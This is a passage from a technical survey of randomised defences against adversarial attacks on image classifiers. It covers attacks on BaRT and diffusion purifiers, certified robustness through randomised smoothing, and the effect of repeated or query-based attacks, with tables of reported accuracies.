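Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so its designers used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computing gradients through the imitation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette and compared BPDA with other approaches. They also tested a version with only differentiable transformations. All attacks used standard EOT with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255.

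| Gradients used by the attacker | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24 | 26.06 |

The imitation networks did worse than ignoring the transformations. One problem is that each output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions away, because each network has five layers with 5-by-5 filters and one with 3-by-3 filters. Random cropping followed by enlargement can move a pixel much farther than that in a 224-by-224 picture.

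The networks were also trained on unmodified pictures, but during an attack most of them receive pictures already changed by other transformations. Since BaRT chains ten transformations, one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain. Training may also have stopped before the networks reached their best approximation.

The full version was no more robust than the differentiable one once the attacker used exact gradients where possible, so most of BaRT's apparent advantage in the original tests probably came from poor gradients. Even 25.24% is probably too high, because this attack still used the mean loss.

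### When a plain attack is enough

While Sitawarin and colleagues looked for stronger attacks, Gao and colleagues tested how simple an attack could be. They took five published defences that others had broken with EOT and attacked them again with one draw per step. They compensated with smaller steps in most cases and with many more steps in two cases. The success rates below are percentages of the pictures that the defence had classified correctly before the attack.

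| Defence | Gradients per picture with EOT | Success | Gradients per picture without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Random pruning of activations | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Keeping only the strongest activations | 100,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Statistical test for adversarial examples | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

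These results show that a little randomness barely hinders PGD. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long attack with small steps averages over the randomness by itself. However, not all of these defences use randomised encoders, and the results do not isolate the effect of averaging.

EOT helped when the randomness was large. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and gave the attacker 1,000 gradient computations per picture. The attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Under the simple error formula above, there should have been little difference. Averaging before taking the sign probably helps because fewer signs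 are then wrong.

They evaluated these attacks with a majority vote over 500 draws, which is close to a limiting classifier, though one based on votes. They also compared classifiers before and after fine-tuning on images the defence had processed. For BaRT with up to six transformations, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on Imagenette above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more effective afterwards.

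Their theorem describes this pattern in a simplified model. The success rates before fine-tuning have the same weakness as conditional adversarial accuracy. The results for fine-tuned BaRT do not, because an attack that succeeds on nearly all initially correct pictures leaves adversarial accuracy close to zero, however many pictures were correct at the start. A defender who wants good clean accuracy needs the fine-tuning, so the relevant result is the one for fine-tuned BaRT, where the defence is weaker.

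### Diffusion purifiers

The defences that followed used much more powerful generative models. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, uses such a model to clean the input. It first adds a moderate amount of noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

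Here z is Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. Choosing the amount of noise involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of steps in Hill and colleagues' purifier.

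DiffPure purifies each image once, so it does not average over random draws. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than that of the adversarially trained networks in its comparison.

To attack it, they needed gradients through about a hundred denoising steps, which took too much memory. They used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the steps. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

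In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients directly through a shorter denoising process that fitted into memory. PGD with 20 draws per step reduced accuracy to 46.84%, while the same kind of attack using the adjoint method left it at 74.38%. They found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EOT, as it left accuracy at 63.60%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also uses PGD with exact gradients instead of AutoAttack, partly because AutoAttack's version for random classifiers had sometimes been weaker than its standard version.

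BPDA was even less effective, leaving DiffPure with 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean picture, so the identity function is a decent substitute for them when computing gradients. It is a poor substitute for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

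Lee and Kim then tested combining several purifications of the same picture. With 40 runs and twice the usual noise, clean accuracy rose by 8.17 percentage points, while adversarial accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate test with this much noise, a single run classified about half of the attacked pictures correctly. The margin argument predicts little change near that level.

The paper's own purifier cleans each picture eight times in a row and combines ten such runs. Its adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, about 9 points higher than DiffPure's. The repeated cleaning is the more likely cause of this gain, since combining runs had not raised adversarial accuracy in the earlier test. An adversarially trained network of the same size reached 66.01%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the purifier reached 42.15%, slightly better than the 39.11% of the best adversarially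 trained network in the comparison.

### Does voting help against exact gradients?

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) contains the most detailed test of how the number of draws affects a diffusion purifier. Kassis and colleagues computed exact gradients with the same memory-saving method as Du and colleagues, and found errors in earlier programs that had attempted this. In one, tiny rounding differences made the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass, and over 100 denoising steps the resulting error became as large as the gradient itself.

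In their version of the defence, the classifier labels several purified copies of an image, and a majority vote decides the final label. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, a similar purifier that pulls the image back towards the original input while removing noise. The figures are for 256 CIFAR-10 images, under AutoAttack with up to 100 steps at a budget of 8/255.

| Draws in the vote | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
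|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06 | 35.16 | 91.80 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 91.02 | 39.45 | 92.19 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 92.19 | 47.72 | 92.19 | 32.81 |

Voting appears to help a great deal, even though the attacker knew the defence and used 128 draws per step against the largest vote. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that averaging lowered accuracy once an attack using exact gradients had made most draws wrong.

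But Du and colleagues classified the same attacked pictures each time, whereas Kassis and colleagues ran a new attack for each row and stopped at the first step where the vote was wrong. A single-draw attack therefore has up to 100 chances to succeed through a random error, while the result of a 128-draw vote hardly varies by chance.

The GDMP results support this explanation. If a single draw were right on only 8.59% of attacked pictures, a vote over such draws would be unlikely to be right on almost a third of them, so the first row probably understates the accuracy of an ordinary single prediction. At least part of the improvement comes from removing accidental errors. Removing them helps against an attacker who can keep trying, but the improvement doesn't show that voting corrects a fixed perturbation that has already fooled most draws.

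Exact gradients also reduced accuracy much more than BPDA did under voting. With ten draws, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy against BPDA and 39.45% against exact gradients, while GDMP kept 53.52% and 16.80%.

Another purifier, MimicDiffusion, generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only as guidance. Its designers had reported about 92% adversarial accuracy. The gradient of this guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software omits unless the user requests them, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient. Restoring the missing derivatives reduced accuracy to between 25% and 28%, even with a vote over 128 draws.

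### A dispute about averaging gradients

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that EOT itself was part of the problem. If some purifications are vulnerable and others are not, averaging their gradients can give a direction that works on neither group. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable ones. This is reasonable if one wrong draw is enough for the attack to succeed, but against a vote or an average the attacker has to change the combined result.

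Kassis and colleagues found an error in the gradient code behind that work and reran the attack with correct gradients. Against DiffPure with a vote over ten draws, it left 38.28% accuracy and the standard attack left 39.45%, a difference of three pictures. Against GDMP it was clearly worse, leaving 25.39% where the standard attack left 16.80%. They conclude that selecting draws is unnecessary when the gradients are correct. Their results give little reason to think that the problem Wang and colleagues describe protected these two purifiers, though they don't rule it out.

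They also tested the extra losses from *DiffAttack* (2023), which push the intermediate images off their normal path during denoising. With exact gradients, these losses made no difference on DiffPure and lowered GDMP's accuracy by 2.35 points. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was more than 9 points higher under these losses than under the standard attack. An attack designed for a particular defence can therefore be weaker than a standard attack with correct gradients.

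### Changing the kind of perturbation

DiffPure with voting still resisted the standard attack, PGD, on almost half of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Kassis and colleagues suspected that the purifier's noise easily masks PGD's changes because they alter individual pixels sharply relative to their neighbours. So they designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels.

The attack passes the picture through a series of filters. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the attacker optimises the weights separately for every position. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, rather than limiting the change in each pixel value to 8/255.

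On CIFAR-10, with the larger classifier and a vote over 128 draws, DiffPure kept 3.13% accuracy and GDMP kept 0.39%. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight draws, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39%. Voting gave almost no protection, presumably because the smooth changes survived purification in most draws.

These results are not directly comparable with those at 8/255, because the attacker could make a different set of changes. The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier placed behind DiffPure to 0.78%. The results show that the robustness of these purifiers depends strongly on the kind of perturbation, but not that their accuracy at the usual budget is close to zero.

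### What the defenders can still claim

Newer purifiers are designed to address these weaknesses. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the input towards a combination of two or three denoised versions, each made with a different amount of noise. More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail. TARO combines images inside the purifier, whereas softmax averaging combines the classifier's predictions.

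They report higher adversarial accuracy than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, including the one from *DiffBreak*. They also found that attacks could severely overstate robustness if they ignored how the adjustment steps depend on the input. Attacking this kind of purifier requires calculating gradients through an optimisation process that itself uses gradients, so mistakes are easy to make and independent tests would be especially valuable.

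The older purifiers also arguably have some real robustness on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, describes an attack on 512 images with exact gradients and many draws per step. More steps or draws did not make the attack more successful. Different methods have given similar results for DiffPure when the final test uses a single purification. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, DiffAttack left 46.88%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% with exact gradients and only ten steps.

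An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has about 0% accuracy under such attacks, so the purifier provides some robustness within this budget. The complete failure of other randomised defences therefore does not mean that all of them are useless.

Failed attacks are informative if the evaluators explain what they tried. When several attacks with accurate gradients and different designs all leave the defence with about the same accuracy, a small change to an attack is less likely to reduce that accuracy to zero. A failure can also suggest what to try next. Kassis and colleagues developed their smooth perturbations after noticing that a vote resisted sharp ones.

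But an attack that stops improving with more draws does not prove that the defence is robust. On Imagenette, extra draws did not improve standard EOT, which left accuracy near 75%, while a different objective and optimiser eventually reduced it to 6.34%. None of the DiffPure results above combined the linear loss of the mean logits with that optimiser, so it would be useful to test this combination against an averaged version.

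Even if the remaining robustness is real, it doesn't necessarily add to that of a better classifier. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network that had 69.03% adversarial accuracy on its own. This fell to 58.24% with the purifier, and to 52.97% with twice as much noise.

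## Certified guarantees from averaging over Gaussian noise

Attacks give only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, so a defender who wants a lower bound must prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Most randomised encoders have no such proof, but averaging over Gaussian noise does. In this method, called randomised smoothing, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and combines the results. This gives a radius R for each picture, and the classifier obtained in the limit of infinitely many copies returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance R of that picture.

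Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise in this way without a guarantee. Lécuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed for a majority vote.

### The radius and why it holds

Let p_A be the probability that the network returns class A, the most common label, on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then

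R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If the defender knows only p_A, then p_B could be as high as 1 − p_A, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.64.

The proof for two classes asks how bad the network could be. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If p_A = 0.9, the network is wrong on 10% of the original cloud, but we don't know where those errors are. They do the most harm if they all lie as far as possible in the direction of δ, because the shift adds most weight there. The worst possible network therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of 1.28σ from the picture. After the shift, the probability of the right label is

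Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half while ‖δ‖ < 1.28σ. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.5, it is at least 0.61. The bound by Pinot and colleagues in the theory section guarantees only 0.52 here, because that bound does not depend on the starting probability.

The argument holds for any network. R is also the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone, because a network with that flat boundary would fail just beyond it.

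### Averaged softmax scores

The same formula holds for softmax averaging. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that if p(x) is the average over the noise of any function of the picture with values between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. A vote is the special case in which the function is 1 for the chosen class and 0 otherwise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing certifies averages of bounded functions in general.

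Let p_A and p_B be the mean softmax scores of the two leading classes, A and B. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. Class A therefore keeps the higher score as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the original gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the radius above.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ allows larger certified radii. Salman and colleagues also show that the untransformed average score changes by at most 0.80/σ per unit of distance, but this simpler bound can never certify a radius above 0.63σ, even if class A has a mean score of 1.

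Voting and softmax averaging can give very different certified radii for the same network. Suppose there are two classes and the true class gets a score of 0.9 on every noisy copy. The vote is unanimous, so its radius is unlimited, while the average of 0.9 gives a radius of only 1.28σ. Now suppose the true class gets 0.99 in 55% of draws and 0.45 in the rest. The vote gives a radius of 0.13σ, while the average is 0.747 and gives 0.67σ.

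Researchers mostly certify the majority vote. Salman and colleagues attack the averaged softmax during training but certify the vote, and the certified accuracies below are all for votes.

### How many draws a certificate takes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 draws to guess the most common class. They then take 100,000 fresh draws, count the votes for that class and calculate a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they substitute it for p_A in R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise they abstain.

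At best, all n votes agree. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). This bound limits the radius however robust the classifier is.

| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | σ needed for a radius of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5012 | 0.003σ | 585 |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 1.16 |
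| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.46 |

Nine draws are too few to certify any radius at this error rate, even if they all agree, because nine fair coin flips all come up heads about once in 512 attempts. With 100 draws, one draw that disagrees with the rest reduces the certified radius from 1.50σ to 1.35σ.

Ten draws may still be enough for a good prediction. Suppose the network labels 90% of an input's noisy copies correctly and gives the rest the same wrong label. A majority of ten draws is then right 99.8% of the time, and with infinitely many draws the classifier would be robust up to a radius of 1.28σ. But all ten draws agree only 35% of the time, and even then the defender can prove a radius of only 0.003σ.

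Averaged softmax scores need a different confidence bound because they can take any value between 0 and 1. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts √(ln(1/0.001)/(2n)) from the observed mean. The subtracted term is 0.19 for 100 draws and 0.006 for 100,000, so an observed mean of 0.95 would certify a radius of 0.72σ or 1.59σ, respectively. Tighter bounds exist, and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) stresses how much tight confidence intervals matter in this case.

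A certificate applies to the classifier in the limit of infinitely many noise draws, not to the average over a few draws that a user might run. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring p_A down to barely above one half, and a vote over ten draws is then little better than a coin flip. Cohen and colleagues let the prediction procedure abstain when the vote is close, but they point out that an attacker can then force it to abstain often. On clean ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

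On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the 100,000 draws took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities directly.

### Converting to the usual budget

The certificate covers changes up to a given Euclidean distance, while the usual budget limits the change in each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, changes within that budget can reach a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover them all. Improving this conversion would require more information about the network, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities alone guarantee the prediction only within radius R.

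Larger pictures need a larger radius. At 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a distance of 12.2. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can also tolerate more noise before the object becomes unrecognisable, but ImageNet certificates are still far below 12.2.

Salman and colleagues used the conversion at smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10 they certified 68.2% of images against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, a distance of 0.435, with 86.2% clean accuracy. On ImageNet they certified 38.2% at 1/255.

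A certificate "at 8/255" can therefore refer to either a limit on the change in each pixel value or a Euclidean radius for the whole image, which are very different. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports 79.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its best model at a Euclidean radius of 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over the image can move each pixel value by only 0.14/255.

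### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. Most papers report it in steps of 0.25, so the relevant column is 1.75.

| Smoothed classifier | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.75 |
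|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (2019) | 0.5 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 6.6 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 0.5 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser, then classifier | 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 7.3 |
| Multiscale (2024) | 0.25 to 1.0 | 76.5 | 39.2 | 7.9 |
| Dual smoothing (2025) | 0.25 to 1.0 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 8.8 |

SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, trains the network on adversarial examples for the averaged softmax. The first two rows come from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which used 500 images and 100,000 draws. The other three come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which used 10,000 draws.

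Sun and colleagues used 10,000 draws, which at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 3.20 × 0.5 = 1.60. The diffusion denoiser's certified accuracy therefore fell from 11.22% at a radius of 1.50 to 0% at 1.75.

More noise raises this limit but destroys more of the image, so the method chooses the noise level σ separately for each input. A second smoothed classifier predicts the best σ, and an attacker can't change that prediction within the classifier's certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The method does well at small and medium radii, but at 1.75 it is far behind SmoothAdv from 2019.

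Progress since then has mostly been at smaller radii. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to give consistent representations at different noise levels. It reached 61.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 39.2% at 1.0, the largest radius in their CIFAR-10 comparison. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the best results at 0.75 and 1.0 among the methods it compares.

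At a radius of 1.75, SmoothAdv reached 24% certified accuracy, or 25% with extra training data, using the settings Salman and colleagues found best for that radius. Sun and colleagues describe a separate 2025 model as the state of the art at large radii, so 25% may not be the current record.

A network must label 99.975% of noisy copies correctly to reach a certified radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, where the noise's standard deviation is half the range of pixel values. With σ = 1.0 it needs only 95.9%, but the copies are much noisier.

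The most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, about three times the certified 25%. But the 75.28% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower, while the 25% holds against every attack within the budget. The certificate also covers changes that the usual budget forbids, such as changing one pixel value from black to white. However, certification greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures, and the SmoothAdv model in the table labels only about half of them correctly.

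### Why random dropping has no such certificate

Averaging over Gaussian noise gives a certified guarantee because the noisy versions of the original and attacked images overlap by an amount that depends only on ‖δ‖/σ. Random resizing doesn't ensure any overlap, because changing an image's pixel values normally changes its resized versions too.

The random dropping in Bakiskan and colleagues' sparse encoder creates some overlap between the codes for clean and attacked pictures. Suppose an attack changes m of the 225 × 50 = 11,250 coefficients that the encoder selects. Each has a 95% chance of deletion, so with probability 0.95ᵐ none of the changes survives and the decoder receives the same code as before. The attack can therefore reduce the share of correct draws by at most 1 − 0.95ᵐ. If 90% of draws are right on the clean picture, a majority vote is certain to stay right for up to nine changed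 coefficients.

The argument still needs a limit on m. The attacker can swap matches in and out of the top 50 before any randomness is applied, and limiting each pixel change to 8/255 does not keep the number of swaps below ten. With one swap in every patch, the chance that none survives is 0.95²²⁵, or about 1 in 100,000, which makes the guarantee worthless.

A designer could get a certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the picture before the encoder. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so everything after the noise, including the dropping, can stay as it is. The size of the certificate would depend on how often the encoder and classifier still labelled noisy pictures correctly, and they would probably need retraining on such pictures.

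The theorem also applies to a vote over runs of DiffPure, the diffusion purifier from the previous section. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise, and dividing the noisy input by √α gives x + σz with σ = √((1 − α)/α). The 128-draw votes used by Kassis and colleagues could certify a radius of at most 1.62σ. Their successful attacks must have used perturbations longer than the true radius, so they do not contradict the theorem.

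Other kinds of noise work for other attack budgets. Uniform noise and Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, both give guarantees against attackers with a limit on the total size of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm). *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy with uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, on a small embedded computer. The usual budget allows a change of 8/255 in every value, which has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, so a radius of 3 is also far below it.

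*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise, which can certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites certificates for transformations of the whole image. In both cases, the noise has to match the kind of change the attacker can make.

### Averaging several smoothed networks

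More draws improve the estimate of p_A but don't change p_A itself. To raise p_A, the designer has to make the network more consistent under noise. Horváth and colleagues do this by training several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For each noisy copy of the input, they average the networks' logits and take the top class as the label, then count the labels over many noisy copies as usual. The certificate remains valid because the theorem doesn't depend on how the base classifier reaches its label.

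A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose there are two classes, and the margin between their logits varies with the noise, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the distribution is normal, p_A = Φ(μ/s) and the radius is σμ/s. Averaging k networks leaves μ the same on average but multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' errors. If ζ = 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55% and increase the radius by 35%. Even infinitely many networks could increase it by only 41%, because they share part of their errors.

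In one example, Horváth and colleagues compared two ways to use 50 times as much computation. Using 50 networks increased the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many noise draws with one network increased it by 28%. The advantage of using more networks is largest for images near the decision boundary. When p_A is already close to 1, the number of draws is the main limit on the radius.

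They also tested ten networks on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The average radius below is over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

| Training method | Average radius, 1 network | Average radius, 10 networks | Certified at 1.75, 1 network | Certified at 1.75, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 0.535 | 0.648 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Noisy pictures with a consistency penalty | 0.708 | 0.756 | 16.4 | 19.8 |
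| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 23.4 | 25.0 |

The gains are modest, and the average radius grows least for SmoothAdv. The last difference at a radius of 1.75 is only eight pictures out of 500. Using three to five networks gave most of the improvement. Among networks trained only on noisy pictures, three small ones together did better than one large one, even though they had less than half as many parameters in total.

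A designer can also average inside the base classifier without training more networks. DensePure, a diffusion-based method, randomly denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote before the outer count. Lei and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. Increasing the denoising runs from one to five raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 64.6% at a radius of 0.5, but only from 38.0% to 38.4% at 1.0, and increased the time per picture from 17 to 52 minutes. Their own network, which needs one forward pass per noisy copy, reached 62.6% at 0.5 and 45.2% at 1.0 in six seconds per picture.

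## Attackers who can only query or retry

An attacker on a deployed service usually sees only its answers, not its gradients. Averaging makes it harder for such an attacker to succeed by resubmitting the same picture until a random draw of the encoder causes a misclassification, but easier to use the answers to find out which changes bring a picture closer to being misclassified.

### Resubmitting the same picture

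Suppose the classifier uses one random draw of the encoder per prediction and mislabels a certain picture in 10% of draws. An attacker with no skill and no access to gradients or scores can submit the picture 20 times and get at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

If each prediction is instead a majority vote over 11 independent draws, the vote fails only when at least six draws are wrong. That has a probability of 0.0003, so 20 attempts succeed about 0.6% of the time. The vote is a simple stand-in for softmax averaging, which also takes each draw's confidence into account. The protection depends on most draws being right:

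| Share of wrong draws | Draws per prediction | First attempt succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 10% | 11 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 11 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 101 | 2% | 34% |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 11 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 101 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At 40%, a small ensemble is almost useless against 20 attempts. At 60%, voting only makes the first attempt more likely to succeed, as expected from the margin argument.

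In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the weakness of random defences to repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier is right on a picture with probability p, it is right on all of N attempts with probability pᴺ. They compare this with a frozen version of the defence, which uses the same random numbers every time. The frozen version is right equally often on average, but repeating an attempt never changes its answer. If p = 0.9 for every picture, the frozen version is right on all of 20 attempts for about 90% of pictures, and the random version for about 12%. The frozen version is better only on average, because there are some pictures it gets wrong every time.

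They measured the effect with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, grouped the labels into votes of n and calculated how often the vote was right for each picture. The random version lost accuracy as the number of attempts grew, and was less robust than the frozen one at every n they tried, including the n = 100 of the original smoothing experiments. The test pictures had only random noise added, so an attacker who first moved a picture towards the decision boundary would presumably need fewer attempts.

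### Freezing the randomness

Freezing could make the defence easier to attack with gradients, so Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against both versions. For randomised smoothing, the two were about equally robust once each prediction used around five noisy copies. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions near the input, not from unpredictability.

The diffusion purifier DiffPure had 67% adversarial accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. Attacks with better gradients later brought DiffPure's accuracy below 50%, so all these figures are much too high. Part of the gap between fixed and fresh noise may only show that fresh noise hinders a weak attack.

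One way for a defender to freeze the randomness is to use the same seed for every picture. Exact copies then get the same answer, and near-copies usually do too, but the attacker faces a deterministic classifier, with no noise to hinder a search. Lucas and colleagues point out that smoothing also loses its certificate if the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker can then fit the perturbation to the noise.

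The other way is to compute a seed from each picture, for example by hashing its pixel values. An exact copy gets the same answer, but changing one pixel value by 1/255 produces a new seed and a fresh draw. The attacker can therefore retry with near-copies, so averaging is still useful.

*ADS-C* (2026), which is about stopping people from training copies of a model on its outputs, uses a fixed seed per input because repeated queries would otherwise reveal the clean signal. The fixed seed also makes some errors persistent, so an attacker who finds one in a security filter can keep reusing it.

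### Searching with noisy answers

A service that returns class probabilities tells the attacker more than whether an attempt worked. Let f(x) be the margin the attacker observes. A score-based attack can estimate a gradient from pairs of queries:

( (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ ) · u

Here u is a random direction and μ is the step size. NES and Bandit are attacks of this type. Square attack skips the estimate and instead changes a random square patch of the image, keeping the change if the margin falls.

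Both methods depend on the difference between two answers, and a randomised encoder uses a new draw for each. Suppose a good step lowers the mean margin by 0.01, and the margin of a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single draws then has a standard deviation of 0.071, and it has the correct sign only 56% of the time. If the defender averages 10 draws per answer, this rises to 67%, and if the defender averages 100, it rises to 92%.

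An attacker can get the same improvement by repeating each query and averaging the answers, but this takes extra queries. If the defender does the averaging, the attacker gets less noisy answers without them. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason against majority votes over noisy copies. The paper's own defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to the input and uses one draw per query.

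Qin and colleagues proved that the attack slows down as the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's step size μ grows. An attacker can respond by taking larger steps, but these make the gradient estimates less accurate, which limits the benefit. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had reported that even small noise neutralised most query attacks. Qin and colleagues consider such results overestimates, because the NES attack almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01.

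The next table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 failed when Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's step size and number of repeats. The budget was 12.75/255, larger than the usual 8/255. SignHunter is another search method.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.60 | 5 | 47.8 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
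| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 80.7 | 62.3 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
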